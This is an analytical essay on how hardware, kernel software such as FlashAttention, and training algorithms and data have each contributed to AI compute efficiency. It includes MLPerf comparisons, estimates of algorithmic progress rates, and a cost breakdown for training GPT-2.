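A year later, *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised it to as much as 75%. The H100 can load data and multiply matrices in the background while other units calculate the softmax, but version 2 made little use of this. In version 3, two groups of threads alternate, so that one calculates its softmax while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this change alone raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 trillion FLOP/s. An 8-bit version reached almost 1,200 trillion, about 1.6 times the 740 trillion reached at 16 bits. The chip's peak speed doubles at 8 bits, but the actual gain was smaller, partly because the exponentials in the softmax don't get any faster.

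Version 3 did not run on Blackwell, the next generation of chips, because NVIDIA had replaced the H100's matrix instruction with one that uses a different kind of on-chip memory, according to PyTorch's developers. Version 4 reached 71% utilization on the B200. Zadouri and colleagues don't give a utilization figure for earlier software on that chip, but version 4 was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13 and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel in Triton, a more general programming language for GPUs. If those ratios hold at top speed, cuDNN reached roughly 55–65% utilization and the Triton kernel 26–34%.

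| Version | Published | Chip and year of its architecture | Utilization before | Utilization after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | June 2022 | A100, 2020 | Not reported | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100, 2020 | 25–40% | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100, 2022 | 35% | Up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200, 2024 | Not reported | Up to 71% |

These papers appeared two to three years after the architectures they were written for, but that gap probably overstates the lag. The main idea of the first version did not depend on the A100, so it could have come earlier or later. For version 4, Zadouri and colleagues say in a blog post that they had released the first code eight months before the post. If the post came out with the paper, the code came out in mid-2025, less than a year after Blackwell chips began to take a large share of spending. cuDNN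 also supported attention on Blackwell early. Usable software seems to arrive soon after the chip, while software close to the chip's limit seems to take one to two years. Since a new architecture comes out about every two years, a chip may get its best kernels only when its successor is on the way.

Over the longer run, this series shows almost no net gain from software. The best reported speed rose 7.0-fold, from 230 trillion FLOP/s on the A100 to 1,613 trillion on the B200, while the chips' peak speed rose 7.2-fold, so utilization fell slightly, from 73% to 71%. Software work was still essential, since without it utilization on the H100 would have stayed near a third. But a forecast based on the growth of peak speed already assumes that software will keep utilization steady. Adding an annual factor for utilization would count the same progress twice, unless utilization is low today.

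There is not much left to gain on the B200. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, improved on FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% across 24 cases, though one of the four types of calculation tested ran 1.5% slower. In one profile, the tensor cores were active for 2,048 of 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all idle time would speed up that kernel by only 3.7%. Counting active cycles ignores clock speed, so a chip that slows its clock to save power can have busy tensor cores and still fall well short of its advertised peak.

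New hardware can also make a software improvement less useful. Much of the work on the B200 went into avoiding its slow exponential unit, but NVIDIA doubled that unit's speed in the B300. Stashuk and colleagues estimate that exponentials then take half as long as the matrix multiplications, so avoiding them gains less. Lower precision is opening a new gap by raising the peak speed of matrix multiplication, so engineers again have to keep the other units from slowing it down. *FLAMIA* (2026) presents 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels for training on the B200 and B300, and its 4-bit kernel builds on a version of FlashAttention-4.

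### The same chip with newer software

A kernel test covers only one operation. Comparing results for the same hardware in successive rounds of MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, shows how software affects the speed of a complete model. The closed division of MLPerf Inference, which tests trained models, fixes the model and a minimum accuracy. Companies can choose their own software and, within the accuracy limit, their number format, so an apparent software gain can come partly from a change of format. Requests are all available at once in the "offline" scenario, while in the "server" scenario they arrive over time and the system has to respond within set time limits.

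NVIDIA compared results for its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, from September 2025 and April 2026. The figures are tokens per second per GPU:

| Model and scenario | September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

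NVIDIA attributes the gains for DeepSeek-R1 to making kernels faster, combining several kernels into one, and balancing requests better among GPUs. The largest gain came from Nebius, a cloud company and NVIDIA partner, so engineers from more than one company contributed.

Much of that gain seems to come from the server scenario catching up with the offline one, as the system's server speed rose from half its offline speed in September 2025 to 82% in April 2026. Unless offline speed rises too, the server scenario has little room for another gain of that kind, so it would be a mistake to square 2.77 to get an annual rate of 7.7. The offline gain of 1.21 for Llama, an older model with a simpler structure, is probably a better guide to the gains that remain once engineers have worked on a model for a while.

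In the September round, NVIDIA's figures show the GB300 running DeepSeek-R1 1.45 times as fast as the GB200 offline and 1.25 times as fast in the server scenario. Six months of software work on the GB300 produced a larger gain. The GB200 was 3.2 times as fast as the older H200 offline and 4.2 times as fast in the server scenario, although MLCommons had not verified the H200 results. Software can therefore improve performance more than a mid-generation chip upgrade does, but a new architecture tends to bring a larger gain, partly because it also brings new number formats and faster links between chips.

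HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that by the next round, in September 2026, NVIDIA's software optimizations had raised performance by up to 1.6 times since April. The 1.6 figure is a best case and may come from a different test than the 2.77 figure, so multiplying the two would not give a reliable figure for the year. The article also reports that a Vera Rubin system with 72 GPUs was 95% faster than the GB300. That probably understates the eventual difference, because the GB300 had already been tuned for a year.

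MLPerf Training instead measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target level of accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Vera Rubin achieved up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra. This doesn't measure software progress because it compares two different chips, each with the software available for it. NVIDIA expects Rubin's results to improve with further optimization.

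The fastest recent gain was on a chip with almost no software history. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's first chip with InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Throughput more than doubled at some response speeds in less than two weeks. In eight days, the team went from splitting a model across 8 chips to splitting it across 32. The comparison uses the same chip design throughout and single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory.

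Doubling every two weeks for a year would mean a factor of 67 million, so this result is some evidence of how fast a chip's software improves in its first weeks, but very weak evidence of an annual rate. The test is also fairly easy to tune for. Shan and colleagues point out that long conversations put more strain on the programs that route requests and reuse earlier calculations.

They also suggest comparing chips when their software is at a similar age. They compared Vera Rubin's results from July 2026 with the GB200's from 2025, when its software was at a similar stage, and found that Vera Rubin produced 5.4 times as much output per megawatt. The ratio would presumably be smaller if the GB200 were running its current software.

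### Quick to patch, slow to replace

A software improvement can reach chips that are already in data centers. By the time the FlashAttention-4 paper appeared, NVIDIA had built many of its techniques into the cuDNN library, and the latest version of cuDNN was about as fast as FlashAttention-4. Developers whose programs call cuDNN could get the speedup by installing an update. FlashAttention-4 also compiles in seconds, so developers can test changes to it quickly.

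Replacing the whole software layer is much harder. Most AI developers write in a framework such as PyTorch. On NVIDIA's chips, PyTorch relies on CUDA, the company's platform for programming its GPUs, and on libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN. A competing chip needs its own fast version of every operation that developers use, and each new program adds to what a competitor must support. In an essay for SIGARCH, a computer architecture organization, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write that alternative hardware lacks support because few people use it, and that this lack of support in turn keeps people from using it.

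Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how well code written in three frameworks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, moved between chips. From each framework (PyTorch alone had 2,898 functions), they took the 20 functions that appeared most often in a large collection of Python files, plus five random ones from each tenth of the frequency ranking. After removing duplicates and functions they couldn't test, they had 63 to 65 per framework. They ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and on a TPU v3-8, one of Google's AI chips, and timed each test three times.

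| Framework | Failed partly or completely on the GPU | Failed partly or completely on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Functions most often failed because nobody had written the operation for that chip. Popular functions did no better, since 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failed on the TPU. Among the 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Sorting slowed the most, from 0.16 milliseconds to 948 milliseconds. In JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, 91.8% of functions were faster on the TPU.

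The failure rates are stronger evidence than the timings. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were short, whereas real training runs for a long time. Some of the delay came from moving data to the TPU and from recompiling code whenever the input size changed, and a long run can spread that delay over many steps. The slowdowns are therefore weak evidence of how fast a TPU would train a large model with well-prepared code.

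The T4 and TPU v3 are now old, and support for other chips has clearly improved for popular models. HardverFokusz.hu reports that a cluster of 512 AMD chips had the highest DeepSeek-R1 throughput in the September 2026 MLPerf round, though NVIDIA's largest system had only 288 chips. The Decoder noted that Google did not submit results for Ironwood, its latest TPU, to the April inference round. But in November, Google (2026) published ten MLPerf training results on Ironwood and NVIDIA GPUs.

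OpenAI's chip is the strongest evidence that a company can do without CUDA. The team started with no existing software and had several large models running within three months of receiving the first chips, with an AI model writing much of the kernel code. Shan and colleagues' conclusion that NVIDIA's software advantage is "potentially dead" still seems premature. OpenAI controls both the chip and the programs it runs, so it can choose which operations to support, while a company selling chips to thousands of customers has to support what they already use. The test also didn't include the newest models, which are usually harder to get running. Good results on a few well-known models don't show how many of PyTorch's less common functions would still fail on another chip, which Mince and colleagues measured.

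## How fast AI algorithms improve

Between 2012 and 2023, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year. Estimates for more recent years mostly range from a factor of 6 to 16 a year, and all are very uncertain. In experiments with small models, progress was much slower, at a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 a year. A few changes that help large models far more than small ones seem to explain much of the difference. Better training data probably produced many of the recent gains.

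### From a small trial to a full training run

Researchers usually test a new training method on a small model first. They change one thing, train the model and compare its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) with that of a model trained without the change. If the change lowers the loss, they repeat the comparison with more and more compute. If it still helps, they use it to train the next full-size model.

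Laboratories publish little about how long this takes, but the formula for running time gives a rough idea. The table assumes H100 GPUs at 40% utilization and a plausible number of GPUs for each stage. The largest run is 10^26 FLOP, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) mentions as the current size.

| Stage | Compute per run | GPUs | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
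| Small trial | 10^17 FLOP | 1 | 4 minutes |
| Larger trial | 10^19 FLOP | 8 | 53 minutes |
| Medium-sized model | 10^21 FLOP | 64 | 11 hours |
| Last test before the full run | 10^23 FLOP | 1,024 | 3 days |
| Full training run | 10^26 FLOP | 50,000 | 2 months |

Comparing architectures takes many training runs. To tune the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, Gundlach and colleagues tried 8 values at each of 11 model sizes, for a total of 88 short runs per architecture. Each full scaling run then took about 12 hours, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

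A researcher can therefore get a first answer within a day or so and a more reliable one in a few weeks. The full run adds months, and an idea that just misses one full run has to wait for the next. But a test at 10^23 FLOP uses a thousandth of the full run's compute, so a laboratory can test far more ideas than it adopts.

The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." One reason is that a gain can shrink as compute grows. Suppose a method has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 at 10^19 FLOP, and the gain falls by 5% with every tenfold increase in compute. By 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 0.84, so the new method needs 19% more compute than the old one. Filtering training data may follow this pattern. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but did harm once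 there was enough compute.

Other gains come from unfair comparisons, since a carefully tuned new method will often beat a carelessly tuned old one. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found very little difference between Adam and SGD, an older optimizer, for training Transformers with the right settings, although researchers had long thought SGD was much worse. Large training runs also fail in ways that small ones don't. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, mention exploding or vanishing gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) and running out of memory.

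Small trials can also lead a laboratory to reject some of the best ideas, because some ideas help only larger models. Training GPT-2 to reason at length before it answered would plausibly have been a waste of time, according to the Epoch AI essay, but such training became very important for much larger models.

### Working backwards from published models

Outsiders can't see most of these trials, so they estimate the rate of progress from the models that laboratories release. The two main methods are to fit a formula that includes time and to draw a line through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute.

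The formula is usually a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used one with a time term:

L = E + A × e^(−αgt) ÷ N^α + B × e^(−βht) ÷ D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since a reference year. E is the loss that no model can get below. A, B, α and β describe how the loss falls as N and D grow. The annual growth rates of efficiency are g for weights and h for tokens. Each year, the number of weights needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^g, and the number of tokens falls by a factor of e^h. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(g + h) a year. If g and h are both 0.5, for example, the factor is 2.7.

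The study used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the required compute halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on this study, rounding the range to 2 to 6. But the interval may be too narrow, because it widens to between 1.5 and 64 times a year with updated data, according to the Epoch AI essay. The study also can't separate better methods from better data, and it struggles to separate either from growing compute, because all three improved at the same time.

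Loss is not what most users care about, and tests of ability usually become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the value of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models within a single family, since these share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, leaving out those trained on a stronger model's output, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the rise in b by k converts it into compute, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

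This figure depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 models alone give an estimate of about 4 times a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year.

The least-compute line needs fewer assumptions. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied it to models from 2023 to 2025 as follows:

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
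2. List the models that reached this score with less training compute than any earlier model.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

If the line falls by one power of ten a year, the gain is 10-fold a year. Scher's median slope was 1.21 powers of ten a year, or a 16-fold gain. A weighted average gave a 57-fold gain a year, which is where the title comes from.

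The weakness of this method is that each line is based on very few models. Scher's results for single scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, and the highest came from models released within seven months of one another. A critic argued in the comments that the results depended largely on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their ability. Removing these two models lowered the average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median is the better figure. The same problem affects the image-recognition estimates that varied about tenfold with the threshold. The shortest halving time in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), 0.67 months, would mean a gain of about 250,000 times a year.

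Anson Ho, who led both Ho studies, reviewed these and other estimates in the Epoch AI essay in February 2026. His best guess was a tenfold improvement per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. His estimate includes post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. This partly explains why it is higher than the 2024 estimate, since early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his number might change from day to day.

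| Estimate | What it covers | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, leading models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Least compute for a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 across scores |
| Scher's own expectation for the next year | The same, with other evidence | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
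| Anson Ho's judgment | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The table is weak evidence that algorithmic progress accelerated from about 3 to more than 10, because the rows measure different things and their ranges overlap a lot. Progress may well have accelerated, though, because reasoning models arrived in 2024.

### When better laboratories use less compute

The fitted formulas have a more basic problem. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. The 2024 formula assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good algorithms, so it attributes differences in their results to compute.

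Suppose a test score rises by 10 points whenever compute times efficiency rises tenfold. Laboratory A has algorithms three times as efficient as Laboratory B's, and so it gets by with a tenth of the compute. Over one year, both use ten times more compute and double their efficiency. The statistician sees the compute and the scores, but not the efficiency:

| Laboratory and year | Compute | Hidden efficiency | Score |
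|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 10 | 3 | 14.8 |
| B, year 1 | 100 | 1 | 20.0 |
| A, year 2 | 100 | 6 | 27.8 |
| B, year 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 33.0 |

In each year, B has ten times A's compute but scores only 5.2 points more, so a tenfold increase in compute appears to add 5.2 points. Scores rose by 13 points over the year, and the statistician credits 5.2 of them to compute and the other 7.8 to algorithms. At 5.2 points per tenfold increase, 7.8 points correspond to 1.5 tenfold increases, so algorithms appear to have improved about 31-fold, although the true gain was twofold.

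If B, the laboratory with more compute, also has the better algorithms, the error reverses and compute looks more valuable than it is. If B were three times as efficient as A and the other numbers stayed the same, algorithms would even appear to get slightly worse.

Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With a true improvement of 45% a year, the fitted rate was 16.5% when better algorithms tended to be used with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to be used with less. Experiments suggest the second case may be closer to the truth. When researchers hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the data, they find β to be about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. A β that is too small makes h too large, here by a factor of about nine. If the whole rate were nine times too high on a logarithmic scale, the corrected rate would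 be 1.12 times a year instead of 2.8.

That is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons, such as model size. But the underlying assumption is clearly wrong, because laboratories differ in efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated that the most efficient developer in their data got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did. The 2025 study by Ho, Denain and colleagues reduces the problem by estimating k within one family at a time, but it relies on three families from one company.

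### Catching up is easier than moving ahead

The least-compute line measures how quickly later models can match an old capability. A leading laboratory, however, needs to know how much further better algorithms will take it with the most compute it can afford. Scher makes this distinction and says that the figure of 16 applies only to catching up.

Catching up can be faster for several reasons. Followers know that the goal is possible, and they may know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also train on the output of a stronger model, which is called distillation. The Epoch AI essay describes an early example, in which a distilled version of the language model BERT kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. On a least-compute line this looks like a gain of more than 30 times, but the small model's compute doesn't include the compute used to train the original.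 This kind of distillation can't produce the first model at a new level of capability.

Mertens and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to compare the two kinds of progress in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell by a factor of 50 in about two years, or a factor of roughly 7 a year. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000, or about 90 a year. Algorithmic progress that all developers shared was much slower, at a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 a year.

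At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. That share may be too high. Compute for the top models in their data grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth for the most compute-intensive models at about 5-fold a year, or 25-fold in two years. Part of that 5,000-fold growth arises because their series starts with Llama 2 70B, a smaller model that was behind GPT-4 at the time. The bias that Whitfill describes can also affect their regression. Still, the gap between 3.5 and 90 is large enough to show that a catch-up rate is a poor guide to how fast the frontier advances.

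### Two changes that matter more at scale

Even a tenfold improvement in training efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with what laboratories have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But as Anson Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay, their designs don't look that different.

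Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by experiment, which avoids Whitfill's problem because the researchers set the compute. They started with ablations, replacing one modern component of a small Transformer (3.6 million weights) with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each block of the model instead of after it | 1.87 |
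| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Newer (rotary) way of encoding word order | 1.44 |
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying these separate gains overestimated their combined effect. The product implied that a modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as a "retro" version with four older components, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9. Multiplying the gains from a list of papers can therefore greatly exaggerate progress.

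The next experiment tested whether the gains grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, on the same web text. For each architecture they fitted

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the minimum loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the changes between them help about equally at every scale. The LSTM falls further and further behind. When a Transformer gets 10 times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to keep up. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute.

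The other change that depends on scale is how compute is divided between a larger model and more data. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and data should grow about equally. With 100 times as much compute, the Kaplan rule makes the model about 29 times larger and uses 3.5 times as much data, while the Chinchilla rule multiplies each by about 10. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the published formulas that the two rules perform similarly at moderate scale and then diverge. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took two years because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding the error required many expensive runs.

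To estimate total progress from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023. The change from LSTMs to Kaplan-style Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6, including an estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Together these come to about 3,360. Since the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

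ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) = 88%

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain averages a factor of 2.1 a year. Spreading the 22,000-fold gain that the paper attributes to the 2024 study over the same eleven years gives a factor of 2.5 a year, which is fairly close. But the interpretation is very different, because much of the measured progress after 2017 came from using more compute with an architecture that already existed.

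At 10^16 FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a gain of about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 32-fold gain in hardware over ten years, based on Moore's law. For someone training tiny models, algorithms may have improved more slowly than chips. But the comparison leaves out better data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Drawing on other studies, they roughly estimate a gain of up to 3-fold from data and 1.7-fold from tokenizers. Including both would raise the total to about 100-fold, or 1.5-fold a year, close to the growth of hardware performance per dollar. It seems safer to conclude that algorithms had no clear lead over hardware at this scale.

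Much of the commentary uses older versions of these results. A forum summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gives the share as 91% at 2025 levels of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a total multiplier of 6,930 instead of 3,360, and Forethought uses 21,400 for 2017 to 2025. All versions reach the same main conclusion, but their multipliers are not interchangeable.

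### Can runs this small predict large ones?

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends their curve to about 100,000 times more compute. There is reason to be careful with this extrapolation, since Kaplan and colleagues got their rule wrong partly by relying on models that were too small.

To test how much the result depends on the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or from 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. A harsher version of the test, which fixed the coefficient A instead, gave a range from 17 to 2.16 million times. That version is less informative because it also changes the losses at scales where the researchers had measured them. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes accounted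 for most of the gain.

Statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25% of the gap. Tuning is a bigger concern. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the difference. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modern redesign of the LSTM reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute. Poor scaling is therefore not inherent to the whole LSTM family, but this doesn't change the historical comparison, because nobody had that design in 2017.

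Other evidence supports the basic finding. When the curves are extended to 2017 levels of compute, they give the Transformer an advantage of about 77 times, compared with 60 in the 2024 study and 20–50 in another estimate. The estimate of 2 times for mixture-of-experts may also be too low at large scale, because Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times, which grew with compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports new architectures whose advantage increases with scale. One of its models, with 7.4 billion weights, matched the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute, though newer training data may account for part of that.

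Scale-dependent changes probably produced most of the historical improvement in loss, but the figure of 3,360 could easily be off by a factor of ten. That figure is within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 estimate, which is only weak confirmation because Whitfill's objection applies to that estimate too.

This has consequences for any forecast in which compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with the formula

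capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it any further does nothing. Real progress is surely less rigid than this, because some improvements help at every scale. But a forecaster who takes 3 times a year from a period of rapidly growing compute and applies it to a period without growth will probably predict too much.

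### How much of the gain is better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, offers a different explanation for the missing gains. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge credits Qwen3's training data, which included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. Millidge says this argument rests on experience in the field rather than measurement, and proposes training old and new architectures and training setups on both old and new data to see where the gains come from.

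Patel and Han ran a version of this experiment. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of them, with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a filtered selection from a much larger web crawl. Since loss depends on the text, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

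Over six years, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x (1.51x per year), and better recipes gave 3.7x (1.24x per year). The combined gain was about 15x (1.57x per year), far less than 44x, the product of the two gains. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, which may be true of the test scores. But their compute gains overlap heavily, so it would be wrong to give data a fixed share of the total.

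The experiment may exaggerate the role of data for large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model then has to read many times. The comparison also does not capture that many recipes make it possible to use more compute at all. But the experiment leaves out synthetic data and material that laboratories pay experts to write, so data could be more important than it appears here.

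Data and scale-dependence probably explain different parts of the record. Scale-dependence is the better-supported explanation for the 2024 study, which measured loss, because practicing exam questions doesn't make a model much better at predicting ordinary web text. The estimates for 2023 to 2025 use benchmarks, which laboratories can target with suitable data. Anson Ho writes in the Epoch AI essay that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence can't easily explain. But he also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so data may not be enough to explain it either.

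Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same crawl of the web, and better selection can improve the data only so much. If synthetic data can't add much to the web data, progress from better data will slow down, even if researchers keep finding better architectures.

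## How to split one gain among hardware, software and algorithms

Training a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, cost about $43,000 that year, $672 in 2024 and $73 in January 2026. Hardware was the largest or nearly the largest source of the first drop, while better algorithms and data produced almost all of the second. Whether hardware, software or algorithms contribute most depends on the task, the period and how good the software was at the start, so it helps to split one specific gain.

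### The factor method

The cost of a training run on rented chips follows from the formula for running time:

cost = FLOP ÷ (utilization × peak FLOP per dollar)

Peak FLOP per dollar is the amount of calculation that a dollar of rent would buy if the chip always ran at its peak speed. Dividing the old cost by the new cost gives

total gain = hardware factor × software factor × algorithm factor

The hardware factor is the increase in peak FLOP per dollar, the software factor is the increase in utilization, and the algorithm factor is the old FLOP count divided by the new one. To apply the method:

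1. Fix the task and the quality, for example a score on a particular test.
2. Divide the old cost by the new cost to get the total gain.
3. Measure two of the factors. Hardware and algorithms are usually the easiest, because price lists and data sheets give peak FLOP per dollar, and the model's size and number of training tokens give the FLOP count.
4. Divide the total gain by these two factors. The remainder is the third factor.
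5. Check that the remainder is possible. For example, the software factor can't imply a utilization above 100%.
6. Look for gains that appear in more than one factor.

Any error in the other numbers carries over into the remainder. If software is the remainder and the hardware factor is estimated at twice its true value, the software factor comes out at half its true value.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two easy ways to count a gain twice. In one, a company runs its chips at 60% utilization and then buys more of them. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilization drops to 40% until engineers improve the software by a factor of 1.5 and bring it back to 60%. If the company now has three times as many chips, it gets three times as much useful computation as before, not 4.5 times.

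The other case involves number formats. Suppose a new chip supports a shorter format, engineers make it work for training, and the cost of training falls by a factor of 1.3. If the hardware factor already uses the chip's speed in the new format, crediting the engineers with another 1.3 would count the same gain twice and give a total of 1.69.

### Why GPT-2 became cheaper to train

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) applies this method to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI did not publish what it spent on training. The usual estimate, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026), is $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3s running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Gundlach uses a range of $43,000 to $50,000. In July 2024 Karpathy reproduced the model in 24 hours on eight H100s for $672, according to Best of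 AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). The total gain is therefore a factor of 64 to 74.

Gundlach assigns a factor of about 10 to hardware and 3 to fewer operations, leaving about 2.25 for software. The hardware factor comes from comparing a TPU v3 device, at 420 trillion FLOP/s for $8 an hour, with an H100, at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for $3.44 an hour. These figures give an 11-fold increase in FLOP per dollar.

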